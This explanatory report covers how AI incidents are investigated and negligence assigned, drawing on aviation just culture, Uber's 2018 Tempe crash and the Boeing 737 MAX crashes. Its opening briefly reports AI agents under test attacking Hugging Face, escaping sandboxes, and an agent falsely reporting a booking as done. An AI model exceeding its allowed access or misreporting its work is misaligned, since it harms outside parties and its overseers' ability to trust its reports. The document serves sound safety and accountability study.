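# Investigating Frontier AI Incidents: How Causes Are Found and Responsibility for Negligence Is Assigned

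## What an incident investigation is for, and what negligence means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's operation caused harm or broke limits meant to prevent harm. Investigators have to work out what happened and why, and someone may also have to decide whether the developer was careless. This is difficult because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on records from OpenAI to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

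### Agents, test environments and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. To repair a program, an agent may read the files, run the program, study the error message, change a line and run the program again. The model relies on other software to pass its instructions to the tools and return the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this software the agent harness. A failure can therefore start in the model, in the harness, or in the permissions that people gave the two together.

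A test environment, or sandbox, is the set of computers where a developer evaluates a model, and the developer intends to keep it isolated from outside systems. The isolation is rarely complete, because an agent that writes software usually has to download software packages, and any connection that allows this could also let it reach outside systems.

A transcript is the stored record of an agent's run, with its written reasoning, its actions and their results. It is the nearest thing to a flight recorder, but an investigator also needs the state of the computers at the end of the run, because the agent's report may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. An agent's behaviour also varies between runs. If it misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, an investigator who repeats the task a hundred times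 has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the failure.

### Preventing recurrence and deciding fault

A safety investigation is meant to prevent similar incidents and does not decide legal fault. In a liability investigation, a prosecutor, regulator or litigant tries to establish whether someone broke a legal duty.

Suppose a delivery van skids on a wet road and stops a metre short of a child at a crossing. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The rain was a contributing factor because it made the skid more likely but was not enough to cause it alone. The van's brake pads were also worn. Replacing them would fix this van, but if the firm has cut inspections to keep its vans on the road, another van will soon be in the same condition. The missing inspections are then the root cause, the underlying condition that the firm must correct to prevent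 this event and others like it.

Closing the channel through which an AI agent left its sandbox may be the equivalent of changing the brake pads. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation group where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators to go further back and ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR also wants them to ask whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably deal with the cause. It acknowledges that a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months.

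Safety investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that dangerous industries with long experience collect reports of near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also find no agreement on what separates a near miss from an incident. For example, an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage is arguably both.

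The two purposes conflict because investigators mostly learn of near misses and errors from people who volunteer them. The driver who reports the skid tells the firm about its brakes, but may also be supplying evidence for a prosecution. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, cites the physician Lucian Leape's testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Leape attributed this to the habit of punishing people for mistakes.

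Denmark provides something close to a before-and-after comparison. In 1997 its aviation authority had to disclose the contents of safety reports under the freedom of information act. By 1998 the number of reports had dropped to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 parliament made it illegal to fail to report and illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and it barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Over the next two years reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The figures are consistent with the view that fear suppresses disclosure, but they cannot isolate the effect of immunity from punishment, because the law also made reporting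 compulsory and confidential. The number of reports also measures people's willingness to report, not how safe flying is. However, the new reports revealed many potential runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway where it should not be, and the authority acted on them.

Companies have similar fears. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this risk influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

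Never holding anyone responsible also does harm. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient safety site, Marx estimated that doctors on their rounds followed hand hygiene standards only about half the time. They lost no privileges for it and nobody corrected them, so the lapse had become normal. Something similar may be happening with AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and found that only 48 carried a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or the organisation running the system. Having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability, and many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response.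 These numbers are a rough indication at best, because the sample depends on what journalists chose to cover and editors began tagging responses only in 2023.

Civil aviation deals with the conflict by running separate inquiries. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate.

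In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works on the same principle. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Nature of investigation*, describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties", and the U.S. Code bars the use of the Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages. In return, a company that joins an investigation to give technical help must sign an NTSB form agreeing not to withhold relevant information. The bar covers only the report containing the Board's finding of probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Definitions*, treats the investigators' factual report as a separate document, so litigants can use the facts in it.

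### Just culture

The two inquiries are harder to keep apart inside an organisation, because the same managers hear the report and decide on discipline. Just culture is a set of principles for doing both. Geraghty's *Just Culture* traces it to a 1997 book by the psychologist James Reason. Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, then extended it to health care. Reason described an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to provide safety information, and even rewarded for it, but also know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. According to Reason's *Achieving a safe culture*, this line makes reporting possible, and reporting keeps an organisation informed about its own dangers.

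Just culture was a correction to the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason argued that organisations with no-blame cultures had failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things, and had no method for telling culpable acts from innocent ones. He added that aviation organisations which had tried to draw this line judged only around 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. If that is typical, most people can report what they did without fear of sanction.

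Marx sorts conduct into three classes: honest error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. Marx's example of an honest error is a driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that someone has persuaded themselves is acceptable, such as a nurse skipping a second identity check on a familiar patient. Recklessness is choosing to put others in danger, and Marx's example is a drunk driver. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* recommends redesigning the system after an error, coaching for at-risk behaviour and possible discipline for recklessness.

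Culpability depends on the quality of the choice, regardless of its outcome. Marx compares two hospital workers. The first took blood from a patient who was bothered by the bright lights, so she turned them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside, against procedure. While there, she also labelled someone else's blood by mistake, and the patient had a moderately severe transfusion reaction. The second worker disliked her supervisor, avoided asking for a compulsory second check, and forged a colleague's initials on the form. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed. Marx considers the forger much more culpable, because the first worker had not perceived a serious risk.

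For doubtful cases, Reason proposed a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether another person with the same motivation, competence and qualifications would have made the same error in the circumstances. If so, the individual is probably blameless. If not, investigators look for faults in training or selection before considering negligence. The test was designed for pilots and air traffic controllers, who have thousands of peers. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and if they all share a poor practice, comparing one with another will make it look acceptable, as happened with unwashed hands in hospitals.

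Critics doubt that negligence can be reliably separated from conduct that should go unpunished. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the safety writer Sidney Dekker asks of a prosecutor who claims to know negligence on sight, "But does he? Does anybody?" Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which Geraghty describes as focusing on future change instead of punishment for the past. Legislators have still kept the distinction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), on reporting in civil aviation, defines just culture as one that does not punish staff for conduct in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

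Whether to punish ordinary negligence is contested. The Global Aviation Information Network recommends a risk-based policy under which an employee who should have known of a risk but did not would escape punishment, though it presents an argument on each side. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 holds that the possibility of being punished for inadvertent risks gives people another reason to take care. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Jane Grall replied in 1983 that a person unaware of a danger arguably doesn't deserve blame and can't be deterred. Their point is stronger for a tired air traffic controller than for a company, because a company decides how much to spend on looking for dangers, and liability for those it should have known about gives it a reason to look for them.

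### Negligence and its neighbours

In civil law, negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The usual consequence is compensation, so a person can owe money for a mistake that a just culture would not punish. A claimant has to prove four elements, which are clearest in the case where the van hits the child.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed care to the person harmed. Drivers and the firms that run vans owe it to other people on the road.
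- **Breach.** The defendant did something that a reasonable and prudent person would not have done, or omitted something that such a person would have done. Here the firm skipped inspections. Courts may weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm.
- **Causation.** The breach produced the harm. If the child stepped out so late that new brakes would not have stopped the van in time, the claim against the firm over its brakes fails.
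- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury or broken property.

Negligence requires damage, so the child's parents have no claim over the skid that ended a metre short, however bad the brakes were. A safety investigator would still want to know about it. Several parts of the analysis also depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. In a case against an AI developer, the parties are likely to argue over how closely earlier tests resembled the eventual failure.

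A negligent person fails to recognise a risk they should have recognised, while a reckless person sees the risk and takes it without justification. If the van firm's manager had read a mechanic's written warning and sent the vans out anyway, the case would begin to look reckless. The exact definition of recklessness varies between countries, and both Marx and the Global Aviation Information Network equate it with gross negligence. Intent goes beyond recklessness and requires that the person meant to cause the harm or, under the network's definition, foresaw the result and went ahead.

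Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. A claimant must still show causation and damage, but the defendant's precautions are no defence. Many legal systems apply it to defective products and to a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting. If the brake pads had left the factory with a crack, their manufacturer could owe compensation however good its inspections were.

One event can involve both an individual's error and a separate error by the organisation. The Global Aviation Information Network reports Reason's view that frontline workers more often inherit a bad situation than create one. The law usually makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if management did nothing wrong. A firm can also be negligent in its own right, through poor training, supervision or maintenance, even when no single employee was careless. For example, each engineer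 may do their own job properly, but the firm may have assigned nobody to check that the sandbox is closed.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent. Its actions are part of the technical cause of an incident, but the legal inquiry concerns the people and the company that trained it, gave it tools and permissions, and decided how closely to watch it.

### Who can investigate, and with what powers

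Six kinds of body may investigate an AI incident. Their powers differ more than their methods do. The details vary by jurisdiction, and the table describes the usual situation in the United States.

| Body | Usual purpose | Power to obtain evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Repair and prevention, often with legal defence in mind | Direct access to its own systems and staff; none over outsiders |
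| An invited outsider | Independent findings on agreed questions | None; depends on the company's consent |
| A regulator or safety board | Prevention, enforcement of rules, or both | Whatever its statute grants, which may include compulsory reports, inspections and subpoenas (binding orders to produce evidence) |
| A state attorney general | Enforcement of state law | Can often demand documents and testimony before suing; a court can enforce the demand |
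| A legislature | New laws and oversight of government | Can subpoena documents and witnesses; cannot convict anyone or award damages |
| A court | Deciding a lawsuit or prosecution | Can order the parties, and often others, to produce documents and testify under oath, and can punish refusal |

The company starts with the best access to the evidence and the strongest interest in what an investigation finds. An invited outsider has less of that interest but works within limits the company sets. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could cover, excluded its own investigation process, and could redact non-public information. The three reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the assessment. An outsider working under such terms can give a good account of what agents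 did, but cannot say much about whether the company was negligent if they aren't allowed to examine its decisions.

Public bodies can insist on seeing evidence, but they tend to arrive later, and a company facing a lawsuit will have lawyers reviewing what it hands over. Aviation partly avoids this problem by having a standing body that investigates only for safety. Richards and colleagues note that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators behind them.

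All of these bodies depend on what the developer recorded. Sidhu and colleagues divide the necessary records into technical ones, which include the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, and organisational ones, which include documented safeguards, accepted risks and how staff could raise an alarm. The technical records help explain how an agent got out of its test environment. An investigator also needs the organisational records to judge whether the company took reasonable care, but an outsider is less likely to see those without legal power to demand them.

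## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018, and the National Transportation Safety Board

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated test vehicle had killed a pedestrian. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own experimental driving system in the car and was testing it on public roads. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

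The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies causes in the car's software, the operator's conduct, Uber's management and Arizona's oversight of testing.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its type and previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

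Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's logs and footage from a camera facing the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
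| 5.2 | Lidar detects her. The software now treats her as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane. |
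| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay before braking begins. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. |
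| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

Uber had built in the delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

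By a rough calculation, full braking at the start of the one-second delay might have stopped the car just short of Herzberg. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping within a distance *d* from a speed *v* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here comes to about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was more than the software's limit of 7, but Tempe police determined that the car could brake at about 9 on that stretch of road. Brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

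The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a commercial interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly before impact.

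Both kinds of automatic braking were unavailable, so only Vasquez could brake. She had looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log contained no interaction at that time. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

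### Causes beyond the car

The Board described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine that seldom fails gradually stop watching it closely. Research in aviation, shipping and industrial control has found the same pattern, and people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving.

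Uber had weakened its protection against this problem. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's competitor Cruise used two. Cameras in Uber's cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

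The division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The division had trained operators to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for such pedestrians.

No public authority checked Uber's preparations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. A car driven by unfinished software with a human supervisor did not fit clearly under either authority. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or publish any evaluation of them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the Board's report, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Arizona did not require developers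 to apply for permission to test if someone was inside the car.

### What the Board means by probable cause

The Board concludes an investigation by determining the accident's probable cause. In Tempe this was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. The Board then listed the contributing factors:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
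- Uber did not oversee its operators effectively.
- Uber had no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency.
- Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The Board attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning an organisation's shared values and habits for dealing with risk. That culture is a better candidate for the root cause than Vasquez's phone use. If Uber had replaced Vasquez, another lone operator would have been watching the same software, and nobody would have been checking the recordings. The term "probable cause" is therefore a misleading guide to where most of the prevention has to happen.

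The Board's list of causes does not include the software's errors by themselves. The Board reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so it focused on whether the developer had prepared for them. It faulted Uber for removing Volvo's automatic braking, hard braking by Uber's own software, and the second operator. Each decision had an understandable technical or operational reason, but together they left one person, who could easily get bored, as the last safeguard.

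Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, refusing to call the event an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". He was writing about safety, but a claimant trying to prove foreseeability in a negligence case would make much the same argument.

Macrae (2022) used this published evidence to reanalyse the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Richards and colleagues count 24 sources of risk identified in that paper, involving the technology, the organisation, its culture and the limits of what people knew about the system.

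### The Board's powers and their limits

Congress created the Board in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation with a 1974 law. This independence lets investigators criticise regulators without answering to them. In its Tempe investigation, the Board criticised both NHTSA, which is part of the Department, and the state of Arizona.

The Board can enter premises, inspect records and subpoena documents and testimony, and it can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. Its party system often reduces the need to use these powers. The Board invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in an accident to join the investigation as parties and supply technical expertise. Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives cannot take part. The parties help gather facts and may propose conclusions, but the Board's staff write the analysis and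 its members vote on the probable cause. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and Arizona's Department of Transportation.

The party system gives investigators quick access to people who understand the vehicle or aircraft involved, but those people work for companies with a lot to lose. The Board can remove a party that breaks its rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a different crash for releasing information without approval, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

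Investigators compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed. But Volvo's recorders held nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the reconstruction rests on data Uber supplied. Someone investigating an AI developer would have the same difficulty checking the developer's evidence.

After an investigation, the Board can only recommend changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contrasts the Board with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules for airlines. After the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, for example, the FAA raised the flight experience required of co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500. Ortega proposes giving a government agency for AI incidents both investigative access and the power to make developers change their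 safety procedures.

The Board made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them, and it asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same as Arizona, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

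The results were uneven. The NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA asking for an answer within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied just before the deadline. In 2021 NHTSA took a different step, ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which gives the regulator information only after a crash. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but when the Board issued its report, other developers could still test there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced their new guidance, which called for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. The state's permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied for one, and officials asked every applicant for more information before granting it.

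Uber made most of its changes before the Board had finished its investigation. It removed the one-second delay, changed the software to account for pedestrians anywhere on the road, restored the second operator and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because it was incompatible with Uber's radars. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved the radars to a different frequency so that the braking could stay on. Uber expected to need until 2024 to complete its safety management system, but it agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020.

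Other companies have been less responsive. In a draft paper on accident investigation as a model for AI safety, Macrae notes that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016.

### Keeping the Board's conclusions out of court

If Herzberg's family had sued Uber for damages, section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code would have kept the Board's finding about the company's safety culture from the jury. The rule makes it safer for companies to cooperate. It also prevents jurors from deferring to an official conclusion that the defendant had no chance to challenge at trial.

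The family could still have used the investigators' separate factual reports, such as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the car's driving system in 16 pages. The distinction between these and the Board's own report can decide whether a court admits the evidence. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a lawsuit over a helicopter in which one side argued that factual information from a Board investigation is admissible. The court still struck the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

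The statute mentions only civil actions for damages, not criminal trials, and it does not stop police or prosecutors from gathering the same evidence themselves. In Tempe, the police and Board inquiries overlapped, since the Board used streaming records that the police had obtained.

### Learning from near misses in aviation

The Board mostly investigates after people have died or nearly died. American aviation has a separate channel for less serious events, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain while approaching Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

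The FAA set up the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA's analysts remove the names, send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish the anonymous accounts in a database.

Reporters receive limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

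- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent in the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about the violation.

A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude can therefore report it at little risk, while one who deliberately flies drunk gains nothing by reporting. This is close to the distinction between error and recklessness in just culture.

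In 2018, developers of automated cars had no equivalent of aviation's incident-reporting system. California required them to report how often the software or the operator had ended automated driving, but critics argued that this encouraged the wrong behaviour. A developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in situations where a cautious company would have it hand over control. Aviation's system avoids this problem because it collects accounts of what happened without using them to score airlines. After the crash, Uber introduced a scheme that let any employee in its self-driving division report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

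### Who paid for the crash

Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the case was passed to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and recommended further investigation of Vasquez. Her office gave no further explanation for clearing the company, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

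This makes the decision difficult to assess. Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a poor safety culture is not itself a crime. However, Polk made the decision eight months before the Board adopted its findings about Uber's management. Federal investigators had already disclosed that the car's emergency braking was off (Fortune, 2019), but the Board had not yet published its full account of how Uber supervised its operators.

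In 2020 Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The county attorney at the time, Allister Adel, reasoned that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for operating the vehicle safely. Vasquez's lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone and that the programme was merely playing on her personal phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, and it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the plea agreement allowed the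 conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that automated systems tend to produce this result. Elish calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. In MIT Technology Review, Elish pointed out that safety drivers often have little influence over the technology's design but suffer the worst consequences when it fails. Elish wants regulators to consider whether a system sets its operator up to fail.

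The criticism is persuasive, but it does not clear Vasquez. She knew that Uber banned phones and could have put hers away, and the Board described one of her glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. Reason's substitution test also points towards the company. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule even though it seldom checked, so it had good reason to expect that someone in Vasquez's position would break it too. Only Uber could have restored the second operator or ordered regular checks of the recordings.

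A civil case would have been the natural place to argue that Uber was negligent, because negligence is easier to prove there than in a criminal trial. Herzberg's family could have cited the 18 violations, the training on pedestrians and the decision to remove the second operator as evidence that Uber should have foreseen the danger. The improvements Uber made afterwards would have been harder to use, because American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence. But the family settled with Uber soon after the crash, and no court ruled on the company's negligence.

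## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: a congressional inquiry, a prosecution and a board's duties

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, software acting on a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Accident investigators, a congressional committee, federal prosecutors, shareholders and bereaved families examined Boeing's part in the crashes, and several obtained the company's internal records.

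### One sensor and two crashes

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and positioned differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Its nose could rise until the wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. When a sensor showed that this angle, called the angle of attack, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down.

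The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again.

The Lion Air aircraft had almost the same emergency the day before it crashed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and its false readings set off MCAS on the next flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-off switches to disconnect electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew could not learn from it how the problem had been solved. They counteracted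 MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times in six minutes.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the incomplete log. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the second crash's false readings on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB (2023), which had taken part in the investigation, concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia had left this evidence out of its final report. French investigators also favoured the bird-strike explanation, and both agencies considered pilot error a contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

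The dispute makes little difference to the case against the design. A sensor on the outside of an aircraft can fail because of a bird strike or bad wiring, and MCAS would have acted on the false reading in either case.

### What Boeing knew, assumed and left out

Boeing's staff had noticed weaknesses in MCAS. In 2015 one of them asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said a pilot could fight the software and eventually find the stabiliser badly out of position. This is close to what happened in both crashes, and the exchange would be strong evidence of foreseeability in a negligence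 case.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, although none of them formally reported to him. Boeing had divided the work in a way that left the person who approved the design unaware of its main hazards, which is a failing of the organisation even if each engineer was careful.

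Boeing also expected pilots to deal with a malfunction quickly, and federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Test pilots are likely to react faster than most, so this was a good reason to run more tests, although it could not establish how long an ordinary crew would need. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to do so.

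Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. The discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million across Southwest's orders and options. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

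In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA later approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours.

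Boeing also waited until after the Lion Air crash to tell the FAA and its customers that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. It had discovered the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to check the company's designs on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure". AI developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

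### The House committee's inquiry

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure began its inquiry within days of the second crash and published its report 18 months later, in September 2020. It held five hearings, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and conducted about two dozen official interviews. Whistleblowers also provided information.

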